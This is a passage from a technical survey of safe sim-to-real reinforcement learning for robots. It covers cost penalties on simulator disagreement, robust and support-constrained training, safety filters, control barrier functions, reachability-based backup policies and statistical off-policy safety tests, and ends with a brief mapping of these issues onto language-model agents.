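
At each step of training, the policy acts in one simulator with randomly drawn physics. The program also applies the same action, from the same state, in n other randomized simulators and compares the next states s₁ to sₙ. It adds up the variances of all the state's components (positions, angles, speeds and so on) and puts the total into the cost with a weight λ:

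$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j}, \dots, s_{n,j}), \qquad \tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a).$$

The episode continues in the first simulator. Any CMDP solver can then train the policy, using the new cost and the original budget.

Suppose four simulators predict the robot's tilt after its next step. On a straight path they predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, with a variance of 0.005. In a sharp turn they predict 2, 6, 10 and 14 degrees, with a variance of 20. If λ is 0.01, the straight step adds almost nothing to the cost, while the turn adds 0.2. A budget of 5 would allow at most 25 such turning steps, even if the robot never fell in simulation. In a simulated cart that balances a pole, As and colleagues found a similar pattern. The simulators' predictions differed most when the pole was nearly upright and the motor pushed hard, because small differences then determine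 which way the pole falls.

SPiDR is also a form of shaping, applied to the cost instead of the reward, and the designer again has to choose the weight λ. The added term measures uncertainty about the dynamics, not danger, and the budget limits the sum of the cost and this term. The off-dynamics correction described earlier also penalises disagreement, but between the simulator and recordings from the real robot. SPiDR needs no recordings, but it has the same drawback of penalising harmless uncertainty. On gravel, the foot might land in a different but equally safe place in each simulator, and the robot would still learn to avoid gravel.

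The formula also adds variances in different units. Measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, so how the state is scaled affects what the robot treats as uncertain.

A simpler method is to lower the budget in simulation, which As and colleagues tried on a real race car, first with a budget of 7.5 and then with 0. The real cost fell each time but stayed above the limit, and with a budget of 0 the solver could not find a policy that met the constraint. A smaller budget also adds the same caution everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate, while SPiDR concentrates the caution where the simulators disagree.

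### Trials on a race car and a quadruped

The race car, a fast remote-controlled model, had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles. Each collision incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a hard crash counted for more than a light touch, and every step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. The second robot, a Unitree Go1, followed commanded speeds and incurred a cost of 1 whenever any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. One reason As and colleagues chose this limit is that the real robot measures its joint angles accurately. They trained every policy only in simulation, then ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

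SPiDR stayed within the limit on both robots. Plain domain randomization did so only in simulation and exceeded the limit by a wide margin on the real robots. On the car, it also earned less reward because the faster policies often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost about the same amount of reward between simulation and reality. The safety result on the Go1 also held when PPO replaced SAC as the learning algorithm.

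RAMU followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials without a fall. This result is weak evidence against risk measures, because RAMU had trained in a single standard simulator with default settings. As and colleagues think RAMU fell mainly because it trained without randomization, and they suggest combining the two methods.

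The robot did not fall in ten trials with that policy, but so few trials are compatible with a true fall rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level. The joint-limit result is better supported because the robot recorded its joint angles throughout each trial, but it comes from one robot and one set of commands.

More extensive tests in simulation gave similar results. Each of six tasks had a test simulator that differed from the training simulators, usually in parameters that training had held fixed. SPiDR met the limit on all six tasks, while plain domain randomization met it on none. For the simulated race car, the test model included tyre forces that the training model left out. Plain domain randomization broke the limit on this task even with the range of the throttle parameter widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

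SPiDR doesn't need many simulators. In tests on three walking tasks, As and colleagues varied the number of simulators from 1 to 128. With eight or more, the policies stayed within budget on all three tasks, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly. With one simulator there is no disagreement to measure, so the method reduces to plain domain randomization. On a task where the policy saw only camera images, SPiDR took 33 minutes to train instead of 30.

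### When the simulators agree and are wrong

As and colleagues prove that a policy within its budget under the new cost is also safe in reality if the added term is large enough at every state and action. "Large enough" means at least the largest possible distance between the simulated and real next states, multiplied by the factor from their cost bound. That distance is unknown, so a second theorem relates it to the disagreement v. With high probability,

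$$\max_{\xi} D_W(p_\xi, p^\star) \;\le\; C_1 v + C_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}} + \frac{C_4}{n},$$

where p\* stands for the real dynamics, p_ξ for a simulator with parameters ξ, and ε for a limit on how far either can lie from the average of all the simulators. More simulators shrink the last two terms but not C₂ε, and simulation alone cannot reveal ε.

Suppose the real floor has a loose tile that no simulator includes. All four simulators predict a tilt of 2 degrees, but the real robot tilts by 14. The variance across the simulators is zero, so the added cost is zero for every value of λ. The theorem excludes this case in two ways. It measures ε with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real robot can reach a state that no simulator produces. It also assumes that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. As and colleagues call this assumption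 mild because real systems have process and sensor noise, but random noise in the simulators would give the policy no information about the tile.

SPiDR can still help with an error that all the simulators share if the error matters most where they disagree for other reasons. Missing tyre forces are probably an error of this kind, because they have the greatest effect when a car turns fast, and different throttle settings also lead to different positions at high speed. The loose tile is not, because it could lie on a path where every simulator makes the same prediction.

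Choosing λ also requires real data. As and colleagues first record the typical size of v in simulation and choose a range of weights that make the added term about as large as the ordinary cost. They then start with the largest weight on the real robot and lower it to improve performance until the measured cost is close to the budget. Their claim of zero-shot safety therefore applies to the first trial, and only if the initial weight is large enough, which the engineer must judge from experience with the simulator. In the simulated cart task, one weight kept the policy within its limit for every range of motor strength they tested, so λ does not always need precise tuning.

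### Training with disturbed actions

A robot with a weak motor moves as if it had received smaller commands. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) use this similarity to prepare an agent for unknown dynamics without building multiple simulators. They disturb the agent's actions during training, either with random noise or with an adversary, a second policy that learns to maximize cost. A third method rewards the agent for varying its own actions.

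With the adversary, the robot executes (1 − α) times the agent's command plus α times the adversary's. If the agent steers 10 degrees to the right, the adversary steers 30 degrees to the left, and α = 0.2, the robot steers 8 − 6 = 2 degrees to the right. An agent that stays within its budget despite this interference has learned to keep some distance from obstacles.

The trained agent guides a second agent, the student, which learns the actual task in the new environment. The student acts until it incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over. While the student's costs are above the budget, its reward also encourages it to imitate the guide. Zubia and colleagues report that guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs without losing overall performance. With some of these guides, the student learned without any safety violations, which did not happen with guides trained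 without disturbances.

Zubia and colleagues prove that there is a distance δ such that any policy that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the simulator is also safe in the new environment. In the proof, δ is the largest distance between the simulator and any environment the agent might meet. A policy is therefore safe if it tolerates errors at least as large as the simulator's actual error, but the theorem doesn't specify how large that error is. A link between the disturbance α and the distance δ is known only in special cases, so they choose α by experiment.

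The proof also requires each real state to translate into a simulated one without losing information about safety. If two real states translate into the same simulated state, every action must carry the same expected future cost in both. A real room with a barrier violates this condition if the simulated state has no variable for the barrier. Disturbed actions are also a poor substitute for a barrier, since no change to the robot's steering in an empty room has the same effect as hitting a wall.

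In many environments, doing nothing is safe under all dynamics, so a guide trained for robustness without a task reward could easily learn to do nothing, which would make it useless. Zubia and colleagues therefore reward the guide for the distance it covers. They also point out that a more adventurous guide can lead to a lower total cost than a very cautious one, because the student learns more from it.

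### Staying with actions learned from the real robot

Policies learned from human demonstrations are another source of information about reality. In the robotic-hand experiments described earlier, unrestricted reinforcement learning in simulation made such policies less successful in reality. Yu, Huey and colleagues instead developed SCORE, which allows only actions that the original policy could already produce, called the policy's *support*. SCORE raised the average real success rate from 37.8% to 89.9%, and the robot finished in 36.8% fewer steps. The best alternative they tested had a success rate of 59.5%.

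This differs from requiring the new policy to stay close to the old one, as the earlier example of the robot arm, the light bulb and the barrier missing from the simulator shows. Suppose the policy learned from demonstrations takes a slow detour around the barrier 90% of the time and a quick one 10% of the time, and never moves straight towards the bulb. Moving straight towards the bulb is the best policy in simulation, but the real arm cannot do it.

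A common safeguard limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. If training penalises the new policy for failing to imitate the old one, the divergence is

$$0.9\,\log\frac{0.9}{p_{\text{slow}}} + 0.1\,\log\frac{0.1}{p_{\text{quick}}},$$

where p_slow and p_quick are the new policy's probabilities for the two detours. With a limit of 0.5, the arm may move straight into the barrier in up to 39% of attempts. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction rules out the straight path, but the same limit then allows the quick detour only about half the time. A support constraint rules out the straight path and lets the arm take the quick detour every time.

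SCORE enforces this through the structure of the original policy, a *flow* network that turns random numbers into an action. Yu, Huey and colleagues freeze this network and train a second one in simulation to choose the numbers fed to the first. The second network can make some actions more frequent, but it cannot create actions the first cannot produce. The version with the 89.9% success rate also adds a small correction to each action for precision, so it satisfies the constraint only approximately.

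The method assumes that a useful policy trained on real data already exists, that the robot's observations in the simulator roughly match those in reality, and that simulation and reality differ only in their dynamics. Even if these assumptions hold, the constraint applies to each action separately, so a robot could move a bottle off the table with twenty pushes in a row, each of which the demonstrators might have made. The experiments measured task success, not the cost of accidents, so they are stronger evidence that the method prevents the policy from exploiting the simulator than that it meets a particular safety limit.

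### Less caution as the robot learns about its surroundings

A robot whose policy has to be safe on every possible floor must walk carefully even on a good one. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) describes a policy that starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as it identifies the kind of environment it is in. An encoder network uses the robot's recent steps to summarise the physics in a few numbers, the *latent context* z, which the policy receives as an input. During use, z changes as data arrive while the networks stay fixed.

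The method also estimates the whole distribution of future costs instead of only the average. A parameter η sets which part of this distribution the robot uses to judge an action. With η = 0 it uses the average of all the costs, and with η = 0.8 the average of the worst fifth, which is the CVaR from the previous section. The robot begins with a high η and lowers it as its estimate of z improves.

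Han and Feng prove that without this extra caution the expected cost is at most

$$d + L_c\,\varepsilon(N),$$

where ε(N) is the average error in the estimate of z after N real steps and L_c is the largest rate at which the cost changes with z. If L_c is 4 and the error is 0.5, the cost could exceed the budget by 2, so the cautious version of the policy has to reduce the cost by at least 2. They also prove that a suitable η exists once N is large enough. The proof gives no such assurance for the first few steps, when the robot knows least about its surroundings. It also assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the randomized simulators.

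In practice, Han and Feng estimate L_c, the error and the effect of η by running many simulations, so a simulator flaw common to all the runs also makes the amount of caution wrong. Their test environments were simulated too, although some lay outside the training range. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the average cost stayed below the limit throughout. When they removed the adjustable caution, the cost started above the limit and fell as the robot collected data.

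### A guarantee for simulators that leave out fast dynamics

Some simulators are deliberately inaccurate. To train a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, engineers may assume it tilts instantly to any commanded angle. The simplified model is faster to run, and a separate controller on the real aircraft turns each commanded angle into motor forces. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much this simplification can reduce safety. In a *cascade* system, an inner part such as the tilt affects an outer part such as the position, but not the other way round.

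If the policy stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ in the simplified model, then in the full model

$$\Pr(\text{safe throughout}) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,\big(e_0 + \beta D\big).$$

Here e₀ is the initial difference between the commanded and actual tilt, α is the share of this difference that remains after one step, and β is the new error caused by each change in the command. D is the total of these changes during the flight, and L measures how strongly the tilt affects the movement. With L = 0.1 per radian, α = β = 0.5, no initial error and D = 0.5 radians, the loss of safety is at most 0.05. A policy trained with δ = 0.025 is then safe at least 92.5% of the time, and a designer who needs 94% could train with δ = 0.01. On a long flight with 10 radians of changes, the possible loss reaches 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any safety.

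All the quantities in this bound describe the aircraft and its controller, so engineers can estimate them, unlike the unknown distances in SPiDR's theorem. However, Rabiei and colleagues assume that the simplified model predicts the movement perfectly once it has the right tilt. The bound covers a slow response to commands, but not wind or a wrong mass.

They tested the idea in simulation, with a target exactly on the edge of the safe region, so that any overshoot counted as a failure. For each controller setting, they started the quadrotor from 100 different conditions. Failures occurred only at settings that made the controller both slow and poorly damped, which also had large tracking errors. This pattern supports the theory, but the constraint used in training did not quite match the one in the theorem. The theorem limits the expected number of unsafe steps per flight to δ, while the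 experiment limited the discounted share of unsafe steps to 0.025. Ignoring the discounting, that would allow five unsafe steps in a 200-step flight.

### The price of caution

Han and Feng's experiments include one of the few direct comparisons of these approaches. They tested five methods on simulated navigation and on a driving task in which a car follows human-driven traffic. All the costs and rewards below come from new test environments:

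| Method | Navigation: reward | Navigation: cost (limit 10) | Driving: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomization | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| Adversarial observations | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |

On the navigation task, the two methods designed for safe transfer earned about half as much reward as domain randomization but cut the cost by more than two thirds. SPiDR's final cost exceeded the limit by less than the reported spread of 1.65. Han and Feng observed that the SPiDR agent sometimes stopped completely to avoid further cost. The driving rewards have spreads of 160 or more between runs, which is too much variation to rank the methods.

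The method with adversarial observations had the lowest navigation reward and still exceeded the limit. It was trained to handle misleading sensor readings, but the tests changed the environment instead. Preparing for the wrong kind of error can therefore greatly reduce reward while adding little safety.

As and colleagues found a much smaller loss in their own tests of SPiDR. Part of the difference may come from the choice of λ, since each team tuned its own method and used the other methods as baselines. The tasks also matter. On the real race car, slower driving was both safer and more successful, and SCORE's restrictions improved the success rate because the forbidden actions worked only in simulation. The loss is largest where the most rewarding actions are safe in reality but the simulators disagree about them. Widening the range of simulators to be sure it includes the real world generally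 increases that disagreement, and narrowing the range again with any confidence requires measurements from the robot.

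## Safety checks before and during deployment

The methods so far try to make the trained policy itself safe. Engineers can also add outside checks that don't rely on the policy having learned to respect the limit. A *safety filter* inspects each command while the robot is running and replaces any that would be unsafe. Before a new policy takes control, engineers can also use a statistical test on real data to check whether its safety costs are low enough.

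### A cart approaching a wall

Take a cart on a straight track that ends at a wall. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most a metres per second every second, so it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop from speed v. At a distance x from the wall, the largest speed from which it can still stop in time is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2ax}.$$

With a = 2, the speed limit is 4 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres and 2 metres per second at 1 metre. The combinations of distance and speed that satisfy this limit make up the cart's viability kernel.

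Suppose the cart is 4 metres from the wall, moving at 3.9 metres per second, and the policy commands full acceleration, also 2 metres per second squared, for the next tenth of a second. The cart would then be 3.6 metres away and moving at 4.1 metres per second, above the limit of 3.8 for that distance. The filter brakes instead, which reduces the speed to 3.7. It would override the same command from any policy, including an untrained one.

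The filter's limit is safe only if the real brakes can achieve the assumed deceleration, a. If the floor is dusty and the brakes slow the cart at only 1.5 metres per second squared, a cart that is 4 metres away and moving at 4 metres per second hits the wall at 2 metres per second, even though the filter brakes fully all the way. Engineers could set a to 1.5, but the cart would then have to slow to 3.5 metres per second at that distance even on good floors.

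### Control barrier functions

This filter waits until the last moment and then brakes hard. A *control barrier function* allows earlier and gentler corrections. It turns the barrier condition ḣ + κh ≥ 0, which some designers build into the reward, into a requirement on every command. For the cart, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, x − v²/(2a). If u is the commanded acceleration towards the wall, the condition becomes

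$$u \le a\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With a = 2, κ = 1 and 4 metres to go, a cart travelling at 2 metres per second may accelerate by up to 1 metre per second squared. At 3 metres per second it must brake by at least 0.83 metres per second squared, and at 4 metres per second it must brake fully. The filter executes the permitted command closest to the policy's own. At 2 metres per second, it leaves a command of 0.5 unchanged and reduces a command of 2 to 1.

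A smaller κ makes the filter intervene earlier. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar parameter, s, for robots that act in discrete time steps. It lies between 0 and 1 and limits the share of the margin h that can be lost in one step, so the cart may use up its whole margin in one step if s = 1, but only a tenth of it if s = 0.1. Finding a suitable h is easy for a cart, because full braking always satisfies the condition, but generally difficult for more complex systems.

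### Reachability and backup policies

*Reachability analysis* computes the viability kernel by working backwards from failure. It first rules out the failure states, then repeatedly rules out any state from which every available action leads to a state already ruled out. In a small grid world, a computer can do this exactly. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an explicit model of a slippery grid to compute, once before training, the lowest achievable probability of ever entering lava. The resulting filter, called a shield, then restricts the agent's moves according to a chosen risk threshold.

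A robot that sees its surroundings through a camera has far too many possible states for such a calculation. Hsu, Ren and colleagues, in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022), therefore train a neural network to approximate the result. They pair a task policy, which heads for a target, with a *backup policy*, which only avoids obstacles. If g(s) is minus the distance to the nearest obstacle in state s, the network learns the value

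$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{g(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

As γ approaches 1 during training, Q approaches minus the closest distance, in metres, that the robot will ever come to an obstacle if it takes action a now and steers as safely as possible afterwards. If that distance is 8 centimetres, Q is −0.08. If the required clearance is 10 centimetres, the threshold is −0.10, and the backup policy takes over because Q is above it.

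Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic also blocks risky actions, but it learns from labels that only record whether the robot failed. A network trained on distances can also learn from near misses. In five simulated settings, the distance-based version reduced collisions by 4% to 77% during further training and by 26% to 54% in later tests, compared with methods that learned from failure labels alone. Adding a collision penalty to the reward instead did not significantly reduce collisions.

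The robot trains in two stages before it enters a real building. In the first, called Sim, both policies practise in rooms with randomly placed furniture. The filter is inactive at first and gradually takes effect, so the task policy learns to work with its interventions. In the second stage, called Lab, the robot adapts to more realistic rooms with the filter always on. Hsu and colleagues envisage a physical test site for this stage, but they used another simulator.

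The Lab stage also produces a statistical guarantee. The task policy receives a set of random numbers at the start of each trip, and different numbers lead to different routes. Lab training adjusts only the distribution of these numbers, from P₀ to P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average success rate in new rooms of the same kind is then at least

$$\text{rate in the } N \text{ Lab rooms} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}},$$

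where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the divergence is 10 and δ is 0.01, the deduction is 0.10 with 1,000 rooms and 0.30 with 100. This is why the method needs hundreds of rooms, and why a university laboratory can hardly use real ones. The same formula applies to the rate of trips without a collision.

The team tested three methods on a four-legged robot at ten places in a university building, with three trips at each:

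| Method | Guaranteed safety rate | Safety rate in new simulated rooms | Real trips without a collision | Real trips that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy with backup policy | 0.708 | 0.794 | 26 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues | none | 0.713 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Random routes, no backup policy | 0.304 | 0.367 | 13 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The backup policy made a large difference, but a guaranteed safety rate of 0.708 still allows collisions on up to 29% of trips. The guarantee also assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the simulated Lab rooms. Hsu and colleagues regard the real trials as validation, but 26 safe trips out of 30 are compatible with a true safety rate from 69% to 96%, and the lead over the second method could be due to chance.

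The filter caused some failures. In one real room, the backup policy kept turning the robot away from the centre, and all three trips ran out of time. Reducing the required clearance solved this. In a simulated room, a larger clearance of 15 centimetres made the backup policy steer the robot away from its target and towards a wall, where it got stuck and crashed.

Abrupt switches between policies can also disrupt a task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares a switching filter with a barrier-style filter on a simulated car that avoided collisions in 41% of runs without a filter. The barrier-style filter was about as safe as the switching filter, and its corrections were 45% smaller on average.

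### Actions that cannot leave the safe set

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, redefine the policy's actions instead of correcting them afterwards. Suppose a robot's hand is at 0.7 metres and must not pass 1 metre. The remaining 0.3 metres are the *slack*. Position and slack always add up to 1 metre, so the permitted combinations form a line. With many joints and limits, these combinations form a curved surface called the *constraint manifold*.

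The policy chooses a movement along this surface, and the controller translates it into joint speeds. Moving the hand outwards by 0.1 metres uses up 0.1 metres of slack. The slack changes more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so in the ideal model the hand cannot pass the limit, whatever the policy chooses. The method needs no backup policy and does not solve an optimisation problem at each step, but the translation requires a model of how the robot responds to commands.

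Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong model in simulated air hockey, where a seven-jointed arm hits a puck into a goal. The arm had to respect 21 limits, including joint angles and the edges of the table. When the model understated the joints' top speeds, the arm generally broke its limits less often but hit the puck more slowly. When the model overstated them, the controller issued commands the arm could not execute, and violations rose. Even with the correct model, the arm broke a limit in 0.1% of episodes, mainly because the controller ran only 50 times a second and the arm did not follow its commands exactly.

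The motion of other objects matters as well. In another simulation, a robot had to cross an area with ten obstacles that moved at up to half its top speed. The robot succeeded in every run when its controller had the obstacles' exact velocities, in 93% of runs when the controller estimated them from noisy positions, and in 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. When the obstacles could move faster than the robot, success fell to 87% even with exact velocities.

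The team then used the method on a real arm. The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% in reality, because small errors in the simulated arm and puck sent the puck in the wrong direction. The arm then practised for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours. After 500 episodes it was playing worse than at the start, but by the end it scored 71% of the time, compared with 30% for a conventional planning program. The largest violation measured in the evaluations stayed close to zero.

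This is the clearest evidence here that safety can carry over from simulation to reality even when performance does not. The limits applied to the arm and the table, which are much easier to model than a puck drifting on an uneven cushion of air. A limit on the puck's movement would have depended on the part of the simulator that was wrong.

### Filters with inaccurate models

Any safety value learned in simulation can underestimate real risks, as can the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues. *Sim2CBF* (2026) derives its barrier filter from forward simulations, so it does not need the model's derivatives, but the simulations must still be accurate enough.

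One remedy is to add a buffer. *ORN-CBF* (2025) trained a filter on synthetic data and tested it on a small ground robot. Sensor noise and differences between the model and the robot sometimes pushed the safety value slightly below zero, but a small buffer zone around the obstacles prevented collisions. The buffer has the same weakness as assuming weaker brakes for the cart, because engineers must know roughly how large the error can be.

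Control theorists can also bound the damage from a given error. Liu and colleagues prove that bounded disturbances lead to bounded violations under their method. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) aims for this kind of robustness on a humanoid called TOCABI. The safety filter's model used a mass of 96 kilograms, but the robot's measured mass was 102 kilograms. The experiments included balancing on one leg and avoiding obstacles under remote control.

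The filter's own training can also prepare it for disturbances, as in *Winning a Won Game* (2026), where a four-legged robot has to jump a 25-centimetre gap. A filter that only avoids danger rarely lets the robot complete the jump. The proposed filter corrects an ordinary walking policy so that the robot can still cross, land and stay safe afterwards. It succeeded significantly more often than two other filters, with 1,000 simulated episodes for each filter, and the real robot also made the jump. *LBA-CBF* (2026) instead infers the dynamics and adapts the filter to them. Such a filter needs informative data to correct its model, and there may be too little time to collect it when the robot suddenly steps on ice.

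### Testing a new policy on old data

The obvious way to measure a policy's real safety cost is to run it on the robot, but if the policy is unsafe, the test itself causes the accidents. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid this with a method called Dejavu. It estimates the new policy's cost from data that an older, safe policy has collected:

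1. The older policy, called the *baseline*, operates the real robot while engineers record its states, actions and costs.
2. Engineers train a new policy, the *candidate*, in a simulator and then stop changing it.
3. A program reweights the recorded costs according to how likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions.
4. From the reweighted costs, the program computes an upper bound on the candidate's real average cost.
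5. If the bound is within the limit, the candidate becomes the new baseline. Otherwise the old baseline collects more data, or engineers reject the candidate and train another.

A trip with two steps shows how the reweighting works. At each step the robot can move fast or slowly, and a fast step sometimes overloads a motor, at a cost of 1. The baseline moves fast with probability 0.5 and the candidate with probability 0.6. A fast step therefore has a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a slow step 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The program multiplies a cost at the first step by that step's weight and a cost at the second step by the product of both weights. Suppose the baseline has made 100 real trips:

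| Actions | Trips | Overloads, step 1 | Weight, step 1 | Overloads, step 2 | Weight, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 25 | 5 | 1.2 | 10 | 1.44 |
| Fast, slow | 25 | 5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Slow, fast | 25 | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Slow, slow | 25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |

The baseline caused 25 overloads in 100 trips, or 0.25 per trip. The weighted total is 10 × 1.2 + 10 × 1.44 + 5 × 0.96 = 31.2, so the estimate for the candidate, which has never controlled the robot, is 0.312 overloads per trip.

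The calculation contains no physics because the physics cancels. The probability of a recorded trip is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the real world's transition probabilities. Both policies act in the same world, so dividing one product by the other leaves only

$$\rho = \frac{\tilde\pi(a_0\mid s_0)}{\pi(a_0\mid s_0)} \cdot \frac{\tilde\pi(a_1\mid s_1)}{\pi(a_1\mid s_1)},$$

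where π is the baseline and π̃ the candidate. The program can compute these probabilities exactly from the two networks.

The estimate of 0.312 is uncertain, and another 100 trips might well give 0.25 or 0.38. To obtain a reliable bound, the program places imaginary bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each trip by

$$1 + \lambda\,(m - Y),$$

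where Y is the trip's weighted cost and m the limit, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is the stake. If the candidate's average cost is at or above the limit, these bets cannot make money on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A large capital is therefore evidence that the candidate is safe. With α = 0.05 the capital has to reach 20. If m = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and every trip has a weighted cost of 0.1, this takes 32 trips. If every trip has a weighted cost of 0.25, it takes 122. Because the probability covers every moment at once, engineers can check the result after each batch of trips and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

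### What a poor simulator costs

The simulator only produces the candidate, so its errors affect how much real data the test needs but not whether the test is valid. Suppose the limit is 5. A good simulator might lead to a candidate with a real cost of 3, which leaves a margin of 2, and a poor one to a candidate with a real cost of 4.8, which leaves a margin of 0.2. According to Tangri and Calliess, the number of trips needed grows between linearly and quadratically as the margin shrinks, so the second candidate needs roughly 10 to 100 times as many. If its real cost were 6, it would be unlikely to pass with any amount of data.

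### One error budget for every update

A team that keeps improving its robot will run many such tests. If each has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, mistakes become likely in the long run. Thomas and colleagues introduced a similar test in 2015 called *high-confidence policy improvement* (HCPI), but in its repeated form the probability of a mistake grows with the number of tests. Dejavu splits a fixed total probability of error among all future tests. The basic schedule gives half of the total to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. With a total of 0.075, the first three tests get 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625, and the sum never exceeds 0.075 however many tests follow.

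Smaller allowances require more data, so when a candidate passes, Dejavu carries its allowance over to the next test. This doesn't increase the total risk. If the promoted policy is safe, its allowance went unused, and if it is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and a second mistake would not count. While candidates keep passing, the allowance settles at about 0.048 instead of shrinking to zero. After a rejection, Dejavu can test the next candidate on the same recordings, provided that nobody used them or the earlier test's result to train or choose it.

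The first baseline must also be safe. Engineers can establish this with a similar test on its recorded costs, for which Tangri and Calliess allow another 0.025 probability of error. If all the assumptions hold, the probability that the robot ever runs an unsafe policy is at most 0.10. "Unsafe" here means that the average cost exceeds the limit, so a certified policy may still cause accidents.

The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same and that the trips are independent. Worn joints or a new floor would invalidate old recordings. The baseline must also vary its actions at random, because a baseline that never moves fast provides no data on fast movement. Finally, the weights must stay below a known maximum. If the candidate's action is 5% more likely than the baseline's at each of 100 steps, the final weight is 131, and a few such trips would dominate the average. Dejavu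 therefore trains candidates to stay close to the baseline and caps the weights, at about 2.7 in the experiments. If the cap takes effect, the estimated cost is too low, so an unsafe candidate could pass the check.

### Three benchmarks with a simulated reality

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, but each task's "real" environment was a second simulator with different parameters. A running robot was penalised whenever it exceeded 3.21 metres per second, and its "real" motors were 10 to 30% stronger than the simulated ones. A navigating robot had to avoid 16 hazard zones, and its "real" version also responded one time step late. The third task was to cross a small frozen lake, where moves succeeded 50% of the time in the simulator and 30 to 40% of the time in "reality".

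Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its 10% allowance. It also earned more reward than HCPI and SPiDR. HCPI was safe but hardly improved, and SPiDR was safe after tuning in the "real" environments. CPO, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that exceeded the limit. Twenty runs is a small sample for checking a 10% allowance, because a method that failed 20% of the time would still have two or fewer failures in about a fifth of such experiments.

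The cap on the weights lowered their average from 1 to 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the navigating robot and 0.98 on the lake. If the running robot lost a fifth of the weight at every step, the estimate could be up to 20 too low, against a cost limit of 5. The true error was probably much smaller, but the formal guarantee does not strictly cover these runs.

Dejavu also needs a lot of data. The running robot used 9.6 million "real" steps on average, which would take 53 hours at the Go1's fifty steps a second.

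### What each check needs to know about reality

| Check | What engineers need | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Braking or barrier filter | A model of how the robot responds to commands, and its distance from the limit | The filter intervenes too late |
| Learned safety value with a backup policy | Training environments that resemble the real ones | The backup policy takes over when it can no longer prevent the failure |
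| Constraint manifold | A model of the robot and the speeds of nearby objects | The robot cannot carry out the commands that would keep it safe |
| Dejavu | Real recordings from a safe policy that varies its actions, with measured costs | The cost estimate is too low, and an unsafe policy may pass |

Filters can work from a robot's first day, and they restrict each action rather than an average over actions. Dejavu needs no model of the physics, but it needs data collected by a safe policy, which a new robot does not have. A slow controller with a conservative filter could collect this data if it varied its actions enough. The recordings would contain little information about fast movements that the filter had blocked, so engineers would have to extend the robot's range in small steps.

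## Language-model agents trained in simulated environments

A language model that repairs software or books travel is also a policy. It observes text and acts by producing text, some of which calls *tools* such as a search engine, a payment service or a command line. Developers use rewards to train these agents in simulated conversations, copies of code repositories and mock services, then connect them to live systems.

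### How the robotic case maps onto software agents

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that many failures of these agents are the familiar sim-to-real gap. They sort the causes by the parts of a Markov decision process:

| Part | Robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Noisy or incomplete sensor readings | Typing errors, paraphrases, requests in other languages |
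| Actions | Motors that respond late or imprecisely | Tools with duplicate names or overlapping functions |
| Transitions | Wrong friction, mass or contact model | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete replies |
| Reward | A simulated score that misses part of the real objective | Fees and delays that the training score ignores |

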